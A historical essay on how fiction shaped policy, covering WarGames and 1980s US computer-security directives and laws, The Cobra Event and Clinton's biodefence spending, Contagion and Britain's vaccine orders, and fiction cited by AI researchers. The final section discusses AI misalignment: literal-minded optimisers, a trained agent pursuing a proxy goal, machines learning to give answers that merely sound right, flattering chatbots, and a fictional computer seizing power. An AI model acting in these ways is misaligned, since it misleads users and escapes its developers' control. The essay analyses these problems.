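In April 1967 Willis Ware, head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded think tank, gave a paper on the risks of computer networks. The Pentagon was about to build ARPANET, a network that would link its research contractors and later lead to the Internet. Ware argued that guarding the room was enough to protect an isolated computer, but that once people could use the computer from elsewhere, a skilled intruder could get in and move through the network. Defence contractors also wanted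 to save money by keeping secret and unclassified files on the same machine, so a spy could enter through the unprotected files and look for a way to the secret ones. ARPANET's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts, begged his superior not to impose a security requirement. He said it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

Ware also advised the screenwriters. In 1980 Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, worried that a military computer would have no connection to public telephone lines. RAND's public affairs officer put them in touch with Ware, who had helped design software for NORAD and, though he did not tell them, sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board. Ware said the computer was supposed to be closed, but some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends.

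Reagan learned from WarGames about a risk that one of his government's own advisers had been warning of for sixteen years. Vessey's answer was less independent of the film than it appeared, since Ware and Latham both had ties to the NSA. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected people would be, although they were right.

Kaplan (2016), in an article on the film, overstates the neglect of Ware's warnings by writing that they "went unheeded for decades". By the time the film opened in June 1983, the Pentagon already had a Computer Security Center. A House subcommittee had held a hearing on a computer crime bill on 23 September 1982 (House Judiciary Committee, *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act*, 1984). The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, had completed a 241-page overview of computer security in February 1983.

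The film may well have prompted officials to act on an idea that already existed, because a general can't ignore a president's question the way an engineer can ignore a conference paper. Bankston makes this argument, saying that a Hollywood film escalated the issue more effectively than years of warnings to the Defense Department.

But *WarGames* would probably have led to no policy if nobody had been ready to use the opportunity. Reagan watched films constantly, and most of them had no such effect. The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) lists "The Return of the Jedi" for 2 June, two nights before *WarGames*. Kaplan writes that Vessey had grown accustomed to such queries from the president. *WarGames* raised a question that the NSA could answer at once, and a directive would give the agency more authority.

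Reagan's question may still have put computers into the August draft. The timing is consistent with that, but the NSA's own ambitions and the news of real break-ins that summer could also explain the addition. A memo from June or July 1983 in which Vessey's or Latham's office passed on the question and asked for computers to be added would be strong evidence that it did.

### The film in Congress

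Congress had been examining computer crime for about a decade when it passed its first federal law against it in October 1984. Bankston says lawmakers watched clips of *WarGames* at hearings on the proposed laws and called the film a realistic depiction of the threat. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) also mentions the clips and treats the law as a result of the film.

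According to the encyclopedia entry *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, the House report on the 1984 bill acknowledged that nobody could quantify computer crime but called its future potential "immense". The report referred to hackers who could "trespass into both private and public computer systems". *WarGames* was a convenient illustration of this. Some members had held hearings on the problem before the film existed, but a clip could show their colleagues how a modem was used.

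Lawmakers also had a real case to consider. In 1983 a group of young Milwaukee hackers who called themselves the 414s broke into computers, including one at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York. One of them testified to a House subcommittee that September. *Attacks on computers* (1984), a summary from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that members of the House had introduced six bills on computer crime by the end of 1983.

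The Harvard Crimson (1984) reported that the Sloan-Kettering intruders, who got in 80 times, set the computer to accept the password "Joshua", as in *WarGames*. They made another machine offer a nice game of chess, also a line from the film. A legislator who cited the hospital case as hard evidence was therefore citing hackers who had seen the film. But the Crimson says only that the film inspired the password, and teenagers had been breaking into computers well before it came out. In 1980, the FBI investigated a case in which middle-school pupils in New York used their school's computer to enter more than 20 others in the United States and Canada.

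The 1980 case comes from draft FBI testimony of October 1983. The draft is in a folder kept by John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later chief justice (Roberts, 1983, *Computer Crime*). The FBI supported the pending bills in principle, but it had seen "no dramatic increase" in computer crime and was having little trouble prosecuting it under existing laws. It added that "no one knows for sure" how much computer crime there was. In November, five months after Vessey gave Reagan his alarming answer, the Justice Department asked Congress to remove computer fraud from a bill on credit cards because it had not decided what sort of law it wanted.

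The subcommittee that heard from the young hacker also heard from Ware. Its report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1984), acknowledged that the 414s had drawn attention to weak systems. But it concluded that the press was concentrating on the wrong people, since the greatest threat "remains personnel who are authorized to access them". It recommended better vetting and training of staff, and a national commission. The FBI likewise said in draft testimony that most of its cases involved people who already had access, unlike the teenage hacker in *WarGames*.

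The 1984 law made it a felony to get classified information from a computer without authorisation. Taking financial records or trespassing in a government computer became a misdemeanour. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 extended the law to people who damaged data or trafficked in passwords. It also covered tampering with medical records in ways that could affect a patient's care.

The medical provision appears to come from the hospital break-in rather than from the film. In *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), the Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the 414s had gained access to the radiation treatment records of 6,000 cancer patients and could have altered the doses. The committee did not mention *WarGames* in its statement of why the law was needed. It did want schools and others to "deflate the myth that computer crimes are glamorous, harmless pranks", which Matthew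 Broderick's likeable hacker in the film had probably reinforced.

### The dispute over the NSA

The objections to NSDD-145 began inside the government. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* noted that an early draft, unlike the Carter directive it would replace, made the secretary of defense responsible for all government information processing, including word processors. The draft also sharply reduced the role of the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. The CIA doubted that a military agency could lawfully protect information that belonged to private citizens and companies. It was also protecting its own role, because the NSA would have taken over some of its work.

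Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office at first approved of the directive, calling it a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) and finding it broadly in line with what the House subcommittee had recommended.

The dispute sharpened in October 1986. Under John Poindexter, the national security adviser, the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) built on the directive to set rules for information that was not secret at all. Civilian agencies hold a great deal of such information, including tax and medical records. (MEL Magazine says privacy concerns prevented the directive's main committee from ever forming, but the steering group above it was plainly at work.)

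Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and a leading defender of civil liberties in Congress, wrote a bill to keep the NSA out of civilian computing. It became the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave the Bureau of Standards responsibility for protecting unclassified federal computers. GAO told Congress in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that NSDD-145 already covered much of the bill's purpose. Both sides agreed that the government should protect its computers, but they disagreed mainly about who should be in charge. In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 with the White House's *National Security Directive 42* (1990), which applied to national security systems only.

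The idea that the NSA should supervise the country's computers came from the people who answered Reagan's question, not from *WarGames*. Kaplan reports that Latham, who was in charge of drafting the directive, gave the NSA the job because he thought no other agency could do it. If the question had gone to the Bureau of Standards, the same film might have led to a policy that Brooks would have supported.

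Kaplan writes that after the fight over the NSA, computer security vanished from high-level politics for about a dozen years. When real intrusions revived the issue under President Clinton, the threat shocked senior officials, who had forgotten NSDD-145 or never heard of it.

### The computer that mistook a game for a war

*WarGames* contains two threat models. In one, an outsider gets into a military computer through a telephone line. In the other, the military has given a computer too much control over nuclear weapons, and the computer misjudges what is happening. An intruder sets off the crisis in the film, but a computer that misreads its data could start a war without an intruder.

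| | *WarGames* | NSDD-145 | Laws of 1984 and 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | A curious teenager, then the computer itself | Foreign intelligence services, terrorists, criminals | People who use computers without authority |
| How it happens | An open telephone line, then a machine's error | Interception or unauthorised access | Unauthorised access |
| What is at stake | Nuclear war | Secret or sensitive information | Data, money, medical care |

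Some of the first viewers thought the film was mainly about the machine. In his 1983 review, which smoliva quotes in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, Roger Ebert took the film's message to be that one of these "sublimely confident thinking machines" would sooner or later destroy everyone. Weinberg remembers that Nancy Reagan broke the silence at Camp David by asking, "Could that really happen?" He took her to mean a computer malfunction that nearly led to a nuclear disaster.

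Ronald Reagan may have meant the same thing four days later. Kaplan quotes him as asking, "Could something like this really happen?", which could refer to either threat. Kaplan then adds, in his own words, that Reagan was asking whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers. New America's retelling puts that addition inside the quotation marks, so Reagan appears to have asked specifically about hackers. A 2018 opinion article in The Washington Times argues that the film played on Reagan's fear of an accidental launch and that this fear was why he supported the Strategic Defense Initiative, though that programme predated the film. He plausibly had that fear, and if it prompted his question, Vessey and Latham answered a different question from the one he asked.

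The danger shown in *WarGames* had a real precedent. In November 1979, a training exercise got into NORAD's live warning system and appeared on its screens as a Soviet attack. Congress and its auditors investigated NORAD's false alarms in 1980 and 1981, so official documents discussed this kind of computer error before the film existed, and did so because of a real accident.

The policies that people trace to *WarGames* do not address computers that make mistakes on their own. The late draft of NSDD-145 covers spying, interception and intrusion, and the two computer crime laws cover people who misuse computers. Jimmy McClary, a security official at Los Alamos, came closest to the subject when he told the House subcommittee that it was extremely difficult to confirm that a running program was the one its author had written. But he was worried about secret tampering, which plays no part in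 the mistake the computer makes in *WarGames*.

David Scott Lewis, a hacker who partly inspired the hero of WarGames, told MEL Magazine that both superpowers took systems offline and put more people in the loop after Reagan saw the film. He cited no order or document, and NSDD-145 contains no such instruction.

The two threats were probably treated differently less because of the film than because of who was ready to act on them. The NSA wanted authority over computer security, and members of Congress already had bills on computer crime. The military was responsible for deciding how much to trust a warning computer. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, told the screenwriters over drinks that he loved their message about keeping humans in the loop. By Lasker's account, he also said that the Defense Department was always trying to get him to take humans out of the loop so that he could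 move faster.

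## The Cobra Event and defence against biological attack, 1998

The closest parallel to Reagan and *WarGames* is President Bill Clinton's reading of *The Cobra Event*, a thriller by Richard Preston published in November 1997. In the novel, a deranged scientist tests an engineered virus on New York. The virus combines smallpox, the common cold and an insect virus, and its victims gnaw off their own lips and fingers as they die. Clinton read the book that winter and began asking people whether such an attack could happen. By the end of 1998, Congress had agreed to pay for a national stockpile of medicines to protect civilians from a biological attack.

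### How the novel reached Clinton

Preston was best known for *The Hot Zone*, a nonfiction bestseller about the Ebola virus, and he had good contacts in government. In *Terrorists and biological weapons*, a history of how the Clinton administration came to fear germ attacks, Wright (2006) identifies several people who helped Preston with the novel. Richard Danzig, who later became secretary of the navy, helped him gain access to people and made literary suggestions. Preston also got quiet advice from Bill Patrick, who had developed germ weapons for the American military, and Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service.

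Clinton wrote in his memoir that he heard about the book in late December 1997, at a private gathering on Hilton Head Island. He asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether terrorists could re-engineer viruses, or combine smallpox with something even deadlier. Venter said they could and told him to read *The Cobra Event*. If this is accurate, Clinton was already worried about the kind of attack the novel describes before he read it. But the memoir was published years later, and the question he remembers asking is so close to Preston's plot that he may have confused the two.

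Clinton then asked friends, cabinet members and even Newt Gingrich, the Republican speaker of the House, what they thought of the novel. Liptak, in *Pathogen induced collapse*, quotes this from *Germs*, a 2001 book by three *New York Times* reporters. After a meeting on another subject, Clinton took John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, into the Oval Office and asked whether a terrorist could unleash such a plague. Hamre answered that it was "theoretically plausible". According to Wright, the military thought such a virus was possible but unlikely for some time.

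### The meetings and the money

In March 1998 Richard Clarke, who ran counterterrorism at the White House, held a secret exercise for about forty senior officials. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had told him that departments would take germ attacks seriously only if he frightened the people in charge of them. Clarke asked another geneticist, William Haseltine, for a scenario. It featured a hybrid virus that looked like smallpox, so that the government would vaccinate against the wrong disease, but killed by causing an incurable haemorrhagic fever. As the fictional outbreak spread through California and the Southwest, Clarke demanded to know what each department would do, and few could answer. According to Wright, nobody at the exercise discussed whether anyone could make such a virus.

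Clinton's own meeting followed on 10 April. USIS Washington File's *Clinton Leads Discussion of Genetics & Biological Weapons* (1998) reproduces the White House announcement, which lists seven outside experts and a dozen senior officials. The announcement calls the meeting a "Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons" and mentions the president's "longstanding interest", but it does not mention any novel. A photograph record, the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998), identifies Young as the moderator.

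Clinton asked the experts whether fears of a germ attack were plausible, and they said yes. This was weaker confirmation than it sounds, because Young had advised Preston and Venter had recommended the book. The two of them and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics who had been warning about germ weapons for years, had also helped Clarke choose the other experts. Reagan had been in a similar position in 1983, when the people who answered his question had ties to the man who advised the screenwriters. Some of Clinton's experts also had money at stake. Thomas Monath's company wanted a contract to make smallpox vaccine, and Venter argued for federal spending on gene sequencing, which was his business.

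Afterwards the experts proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million on a stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines. Young had first suggested about $100 million a year, but Lederberg held out for at least five times as much.

On 22 May Clinton announced three directives, on terrorism, on computer and other critical networks, and on keeping the government running after an attack. The first made Clarke national coordinator for counterterrorism. In a fact sheet issued that day, *Preparedness for a Biological Weapons Attack* (1998), the White House promised better disease surveillance, training for emergency crews, a civilian stockpile and research on new medicines. In June Clinton asked Congress for about $300 million extra to defend against biological and chemical terrorism, and Congress approved most of it. Wright reports that the health department's budget for countering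 germ attacks rose from $15.9 million in fiscal 1998 to $173.1 million in 1999 and about $278 million in 2000.

### What was already under way

Earlier events may also help explain the elevenfold increase in the year after the president read the novel. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. Investigators learned that it had also tried to use anthrax. The US Senate held hearings, and a staff report of March 1996 concluded that an attack on the United States was only a matter of time and that such a plot was "no longer the stuff of science fiction or adventure movies". Later that year Congress authorised $42.6 million to train and equip local and national response teams. When Salon (1997) reviewed the novel in December 1997, it mentioned three years of study and numerous war games about attacks on cities.

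Iraq was a second cause. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, the Iraqi government admitted that its former germ weapons programme had been much larger than it had disclosed. In the autumn of 1997 Iraq was blocking United Nations inspectors, and Clinton was considering air strikes. On 16 November Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and claimed that that much anthrax would kill half of Washington, which Wright calls a wild overestimate. The Pentagon then ordered anthrax vaccinations for 1.4 million active troops and a million reservists and civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Poor Man's Nukes* (1998).

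The Soviet programme is the strongest alternative to the novel as the source of the idea of an engineered virus. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the organisation that hid much of the Soviet germ weapons work, had defected in 1992, and Patrick, Preston's adviser, led the CIA team that debriefed him. When Alibek went public in February 1998, he said that Soviet scientists had made hybrids of smallpox and other lethal viruses. In October 1997, a month before Preston's book came out, a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had also proposed that the military draw on university and industry biotechnology for its defences.

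Clarke (1999) gave the official explanation in a medical journal article, *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, which cites Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo but doesn't mention the novel. The omission proves little about the novel's influence, since few officials would tell doctors that fiction had inspired their budget.

Clinton spoke more openly in *Interview of the President by the New York Times* (White House, 21 January 1999). When reporters asked how he had become interested in the subject, he first cited the attacks on the World Trade Center, the Tokyo subway and Oklahoma City. He then discussed the Soviet weapons programmes and computer hackers before turning to novels, remarking that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong". He had found Preston's sources "fairly credible". He also mentioned a thriller about terrorists who shut down telephone networks, but couldn't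 remember its title.

This interview is unusually good evidence because a sitting president named the book himself. But he gave the interview a year after reading the novel, as part of publicity for the next budget, and he had an obvious reason to put the real attacks ahead of the novel.

### How much is left for the novel

The United States already had a policy on germ attacks by 1996, so *The Cobra Event* cannot explain why it had one. The scholar Martha Crenshaw, whom Time quotes in a history of the stockpile, makes the narrower claim that Clinton held the April roundtable because he had read the book. This is plausible, since the roundtable's title is closer to the novel's subject than to Iraqi anthrax, and Clinton had spent the winter asking people about the plot. Steven Simon, who worked on Clarke's staff, thought the president had made up his mind before the experts arrived.

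The novel's particular threat had less influence on the budget. The June request included $51 million for the stockpile, $43 million for detecting disease and sharing information about it, and $10 million for biomedical research, including gene sequencing. According to the fact sheet, officials would choose medicines based on the germs that terrorists or hostile states were most likely to have. Preparing for Preston's virus would have required different choices, because no medicine for it existed.

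The exercise and the experts' advice are closer to the book. Haseltine's hybrid closely resembles Preston's, and the experts urged research on engineered germs that nobody was known to have made into weapons. Wright thinks this interest in engineered organisms needs a special explanation, because there was no evidence that hostile states had them. The novel may be part of the explanation. But Lederberg had published a warning about new biotechnology in August 1997, and Alibek's claims supported the same concern, so the idea would have reached the White House without Preston.

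The book's most likely effect was therefore to make the threat more prominent in Clinton's mind. He already believed that germ weapons were dangerous, and the book made him raise the subject with friends and opponents alike. Officials who had for years wanted more money then had a president asking them for plans. The book may have brought the April meeting forward by some months, though no document shows when he would otherwise have held it.

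### Exotic viruses and ordinary disease

MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the new spending an exaggerated response to a work of fiction. C. J. Peters, a leading expert on dangerous viruses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said of Preston's invention, "No way in hell it would work." Peters's rough and conservative estimate was that Ebola, Lassa fever and similar viruses killed about 6,000 people a year worldwide. The article compared this with 3 million deaths from tuberculosis and 2.7 million from malaria, and argued for spending the money on vaccines for common diseases instead.

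Past deaths are a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe, which might kill nobody for decades and then many people at once. A 1 percent chance each year of an attack that killed a million people would average 10,000 deaths a year, far fewer than tuberculosis causes but enough to justify some spending. The dispute is over whether the chance was anywhere near 1 percent, and the history Wright cites suggests it was far lower. A study of 269 alleged uses of biological agents in the twentieth century found only five in which terrorists had used them or tried to. Nobody died in any of the five, and people were hurt in only one, when a cult in Oregon put salmonella in salad bars.

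Terrorism specialists objected for a different reason. They thought the administration should have been studying what terrorists did, which was mostly to use bombs, instead of asking what they could conceivably do. Paul Pillar, then deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, later recalled that emergency exercises always featured a chemical or biological attack and never a conventional one. Congress's auditors complained repeatedly that nobody had properly assessed the threat. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) dated the administration's alarm from the moment the novel reached the top of Clinton's reading list, but that account leaves out the hearings and spending of 1995 to 1997.

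The alarm may also have interested terrorists in these weapons. In 2001 a reporter in Kabul obtained a computer that al-Qaeda had left behind. It contained a letter of April 1999 in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, discussed chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. He could have got this impression from Cohen's demonstration with the bag of sugar as easily as from a novel.

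Defenders of the spending replied that it would be useful even if no attack ever came. A laboratory that can identify anthrax quickly can also identify influenza, and a doctor who reports a strange cluster of fevers doesn't need to know whether a terrorist caused it. Michael Osterholm, a state epidemiologist speaking for the American Society for Microbiology, told the Senate that none of the new capacity would be "inactive or wasted". The 1999 budget partly supports his claim, since $62 million of the health department's $173.1 million, more than a third, was for strengthening public health services at the CDC and locally.

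The argument is much weaker for research and for drugs against particular weapons. An antidote to nerve gas, for example, doesn't help in a measles outbreak. By fiscal 2004 the government had spent $14.5 billion on civilian biodefence, and the following year more than 700 biologists wrote to the director of the National Institutes of Health to complain that biodefence was taking money from public health research. Two reports in 2004 warned that federal biodefence grants were replacing state health budgets instead of adding to them. Most of the biodefence money came after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, so it would be unfair to blame a novel from 1997. The letters, which contained a germ that armies had studied for decades, killed five people and did not cause an epidemic.

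### Contagion and Britain's vaccine orders

A British minister has credited a film about a natural outbreak. In *Contagion* (2011), a virus spreads from an infected pig to people around the world, and the vaccine is so scarce at first that the authorities hold a lottery by date of birth. On 3 February 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a radio interviewer asked the health secretary, Matt Hancock, whether the film had influenced his vaccine orders.

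Hancock said *Contagion* had shown him that the most stressful moment comes after scientists have a vaccine, when there is "a huge row about the order of priority". BBC's *Covid* reports that he therefore insisted on two doses for every adult and asked early for advice on who should be vaccinated first. He added that the film was not his "primary" source, and in a television interview reported in ITV News' *Covid* (2021), he said it "wasn't my only source".

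A former adviser gave Sky News a stronger account, which IFLScience repeats. The adviser said Hancock kept bringing up the end of the film and expected a global scramble from the start. Officials had advised him to buy 30 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and he bought 100 million.

The orders are well established, but the evidence for the film's influence comes only from Hancock and one unnamed adviser. By February 2021 Britain had secured 407 million doses of various vaccines and was working through a list of nine priority groups. Britain has a little over 50 million adults, so giving each two doses would take just over 100 million, and that calculation alone would have led to much the same order. Thirty million doses would have covered 15 million people. Britain also had a standing committee to advise on who should get vaccines first, and it would have had to rank people for this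 vaccine whether or not Hancock had seen *Contagion*.

Hancock also had reason to welcome the question. That week the European Union was in a public dispute with AstraZeneca over late deliveries, and Britain's large order looked far-sighted. Bush (2021), in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, argued that praising the film let Hancock avoid drawing attention to failures outside his department. A memo from the spring of 2020 that mentioned the film, or recorded why he had rejected 30 million doses, would be much better evidence than anything he said after the vaccine had worked.

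If Hancock's account is true, he used *Contagion* more carefully than Clinton, according to his critics, used *The Cobra Event*. The pandemic had already begun, so the film could not mislead Hancock about whether one was likely. It drew his attention to the later fight over scarce vaccine doses, and he could check whether they would be scarce by comparing the number of doses with the number of people.

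### Viewers' attitudes to biotechnology

Surveys suggest that fiction about biology does not simply make people afraid of it. Nisbet and Goidel (2007) found that people who watched more science fiction tended to be more supportive of therapeutic cloning, the creation of cloned embryos to obtain cells for medical treatment. Eichmeier and colleagues (2023) found a similar association for gene editing, and other researchers have found one for artificial intelligence. These findings are surprising because the scientists in such films often come to regret their work.

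As with the survey of *Hunger Games* readers, this correlation cannot show whether the viewing or the attitude came first. Some other factor, such as a general enthusiasm for technology, may also lead people both to watch and to approve.

An invented example shows how large a gap such enthusiasm can produce. In a group of 1,000 people, half are keen on new technology. Seventy percent of the keen half and 40 percent of the others support gene editing, and films have changed nobody's mind. But 400 of the keen people watch science fiction regularly, compared with only 100 of the others. Among the 500 regular viewers, 320 (64 percent) support gene editing, compared with 230 (46 percent) of the 500 people who don't watch regularly. A pollster would therefore find an 18-point gap between the two groups.

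Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing viewers with non-viewers of the same age, education and politics, but they can adjust only for what they measured. In the gene-editing study, people who followed science news also tended to be more supportive, as one would expect if an interest in science explained their viewing, their news habits and their support.

Support for a technology also doesn't show how likely someone thinks its misuse is. Clinton told the *New York Times* that the Human Genome Project could be misused, but that its advantages "dwarf the disadvantages". In a survey he would have counted as a thriller reader who strongly favoured biotechnology, and the results would not have shown that he lay awake worrying about germ weapons.

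## The fiction AI researchers drew on, from Erewhon to superintelligence

Reagan and Clinton each asked experts whether a story could come true, but in artificial intelligence the experts themselves brought up fiction. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited the Victorian novel *Erewhon* in 1951. The mathematician Norbert Wiener retold a ghost story to scientists in 1960, and the statistician I. J. Good recommended taking science fiction seriously in 1965. Their texts survive, so we can compare each story with the argument that cites it.

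Researchers who cite these stories may have taken their threat models from fiction, or they may have worked out the danger by thinking about machines and then picked a story that readers would know. If a story was the source, the argument should follow the story's steps, and no earlier version of the argument should exist without the story. Neither test is decisive, because people forget where their ideas came from.

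### Turing and Erewhon

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for BBC radio, proposed building a simple machine and educating it. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time, the machine would treat other conditions as desirable because they had regularly accompanied pleasure.

Turing discussed the consequences only at the end. He thought that once the method worked, machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

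In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, published in 1872, a traveller finds a country that destroyed its newer machines after a scholar persuaded the inhabitants that machines were evolving much faster than people. In the scholar's treatise, machines can gain control without being clever, because people feed them, repair them and build improved versions until people cannot live without them. Turing borrowed this outcome and a name for it from Butler, but his machines take control because they think better than people do.

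Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, changed his mind about Butler. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), he told readers not to take Butler's foresight "too seriously", because nobody in Butler's day could have understood how automatic machines behave. He worried more about people who would use machines to control other people.

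In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) sided with Butler against those who had "pooh-poohed" the danger, and wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer as machines improved. He now had a working example, a program that learned to play checkers and could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. *Erewhon* can't explain why Wiener changed his view in those six years, because the novel had stayed the same.

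### The literal wish

The story Wiener used most was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant-major back from India shows an English couple a dried paw that grants three wishes. The father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed their son. The company admits no responsibility but offers the parents £200.

In his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener drew from folk tales the moral that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected automation to carry out instructions just as literally, and he also gave examples from industry and war.

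| Case | Instruction | What happens | What the instruction left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Monkey's Paw" | Bring £200 | The money arrives as compensation for a death | The son must live |
| "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" | Fetch water | An enchanted broom keeps fetching until the boy nearly drowns | Stop when the tub is full |
| Wiener's bottle factory | Produce as much as possible | The owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse of unsaleable bottles | Make only what people will buy |
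| Wiener's war machine | Win the war game on points | The machine wins and its own country perishes | The country must survive |

The wish can be restated without magic. An optimiser is a system that compares the actions open to it and takes the one that scores highest on a stated objective. If R(a) is the score that an action a earns on the objective someone wrote down, and C(a) is the cost of everything they forgot to mention, then what they really care about is

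V(a) = R(a) − C(a).

The optimiser maximises R. The result is harmful when the action with the highest R also has a large C.

Suppose the paw's objective is to maximise the chance that £200 arrives this week, and it has three options. A forgotten legacy has a 5 percent chance of paying out in time, a bet on a horse 10 percent and a fatal accident at the factory 95 percent. The paw picks the accident, although the parents would have much preferred the bet. If they add that their son must not be hurt, the best remaining option may be an accident to their daughter. Each added condition rules out only a harm that somebody thought of beforehand.

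If the monkey's paw could only fix horse races, the same careless wish would have done little harm. An objective that is safe in a weak system can therefore be dangerous in a powerful one. Wiener thought human weakness had so far "shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later generalised the problem, arguing that when an objective covers only some of the things that matter, an optimiser will often push the rest to extremes if that improves its score even slightly. His favourite example is the story of King Midas.

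Wiener also worried that a machine could act too fast for anyone to intervene. People usually see how things are going and change course before a wish is fully carried out. The apprentice couldn't, because he didn't know the spell that stops the broom and would have drowned before he could look it up. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could grab. If people can't intervene in time, he argued, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want.

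### What the fable leaves out

Unlike most robot stories, the fable shows that a machine can do harm by working exactly as instructed, even if it is well built and has no malice.

But the monkey's paw is a poor model of an indifferent optimiser, because the suffering it causes is deliberate. In the story, a holy man enchanted it to prove the folly of defying fate. An indifferent optimiser would take the easiest route to £200, which in most households would not involve a death. Jacobs chose a death because he was writing a horror story, and fictional evidence is unreliable because writers select events for such reasons. The *Arabian Nights* tale of the fisherman and the genie is an even worse model. Wiener listed it in 1960 among stories of literal-minded magic, but the genie acts out of malice, having vowed to kill whoever frees him.

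The fable also cannot show how a system that learns comes to have an objective. In 1954 Wiener wrote that a machine that could not learn would be literal-minded, like the paw, while one that could learn would be like the genie and would "in no way be obliged" to make decisions that people would have made or could accept. By 1964 he was describing learning machines as literal-minded too. He had used the same story for two different technical claims, which suggests that it illustrated his reasoning but was not the source of it.

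The 1954 distinction is closer to how AI works now. Developers choose examples and a training signal, then adjust a neural network until it scores well, rather than writing a purpose into it. The network may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained a system to play a simple video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the system often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway.

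Turing's schoolmaster allows for a kind of failure that the monkey's paw story doesn't, because nobody teaches the paw anything. A teacher who presses the pleasure key whenever an answer sounds right may train the machine to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are. Since Turing's teacher can't look inside the machine, he might not notice for a long time.

The best systems are also no longer well described as literal-minded. A current language model asked for help raising £200 will normally assume that the user's children should survive. But a system that understands exactly what its developers meant can still be misaligned, because it may not pursue what they wanted, just as a con man understands his victim's wishes without trying to fulfil them.

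### Asimov's Three Laws

Isaac Asimov, a biochemist who wrote science fiction, was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers. He thought engineers would build safeguards into robots as they do into other tools. In his 1942 story "Runaround", he set out these safeguards as three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

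Asimov's plots depend on the laws not working smoothly. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. The selenium pool is dangerous to robots, and because Speedy was expensive, the manufacturer had strengthened his Third Law, which requires him to protect himself. Speedy walks towards the pool until that law balances the order, then circles the pool for hours.

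Suppose the order pulls him toward the pool with a constant strength of 4, while the danger pushes him away with a strength of 20/d, where d is his distance from the pool in kilometres. The two balance at 5 kilometres, so he gets stuck there, retreating whenever he moves closer and returning whenever he moves farther away. A firmer order, with a strength of 10, would have brought him only to within 2 kilometres. One of the men breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which triggers the First Law. Both men nearly die even though every law operates as its designers intended.

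Other Asimov stories depend on what the words of the Three Laws mean. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so he tells everyone what they want to hear, much as chatbots sometimes flatter their users.

Some researchers took Asimov's laws as a starting point. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked what the First Law would require of a software agent, and found that the difficult part was defining harm. An agent told to free up disk space could do so by deleting irreplaceable files. Like the monkey's paw, it would grant the request in a harmful way, but the researchers could write down a partial remedy and test it. They proposed ways to tell an agent which conditions it must not disturb and which it must restore afterwards.

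In July 2004, when the film *I, Robot* was opening in cinemas, the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, launched a website called 3 Laws Unsafe to argue that rules like Asimov's would not make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky thought developers should get an AI's goals right to begin with, rather than build a mind with unsuitable goals and then restrain it with prohibitions.

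The film largely agreed with the campaigners about the laws. Its central computer reasons that the First Law obliges it to seize power, because people keep harming themselves. The campaigners were correcting the belief that the laws would make robots safe. Neither the film nor Asimov's stories endorsed that belief, but many people had probably picked it up from hearing the laws quoted on their own. Nobody appears to have measured whether the website changed any minds.

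### Good, HAL and the intelligence explosion

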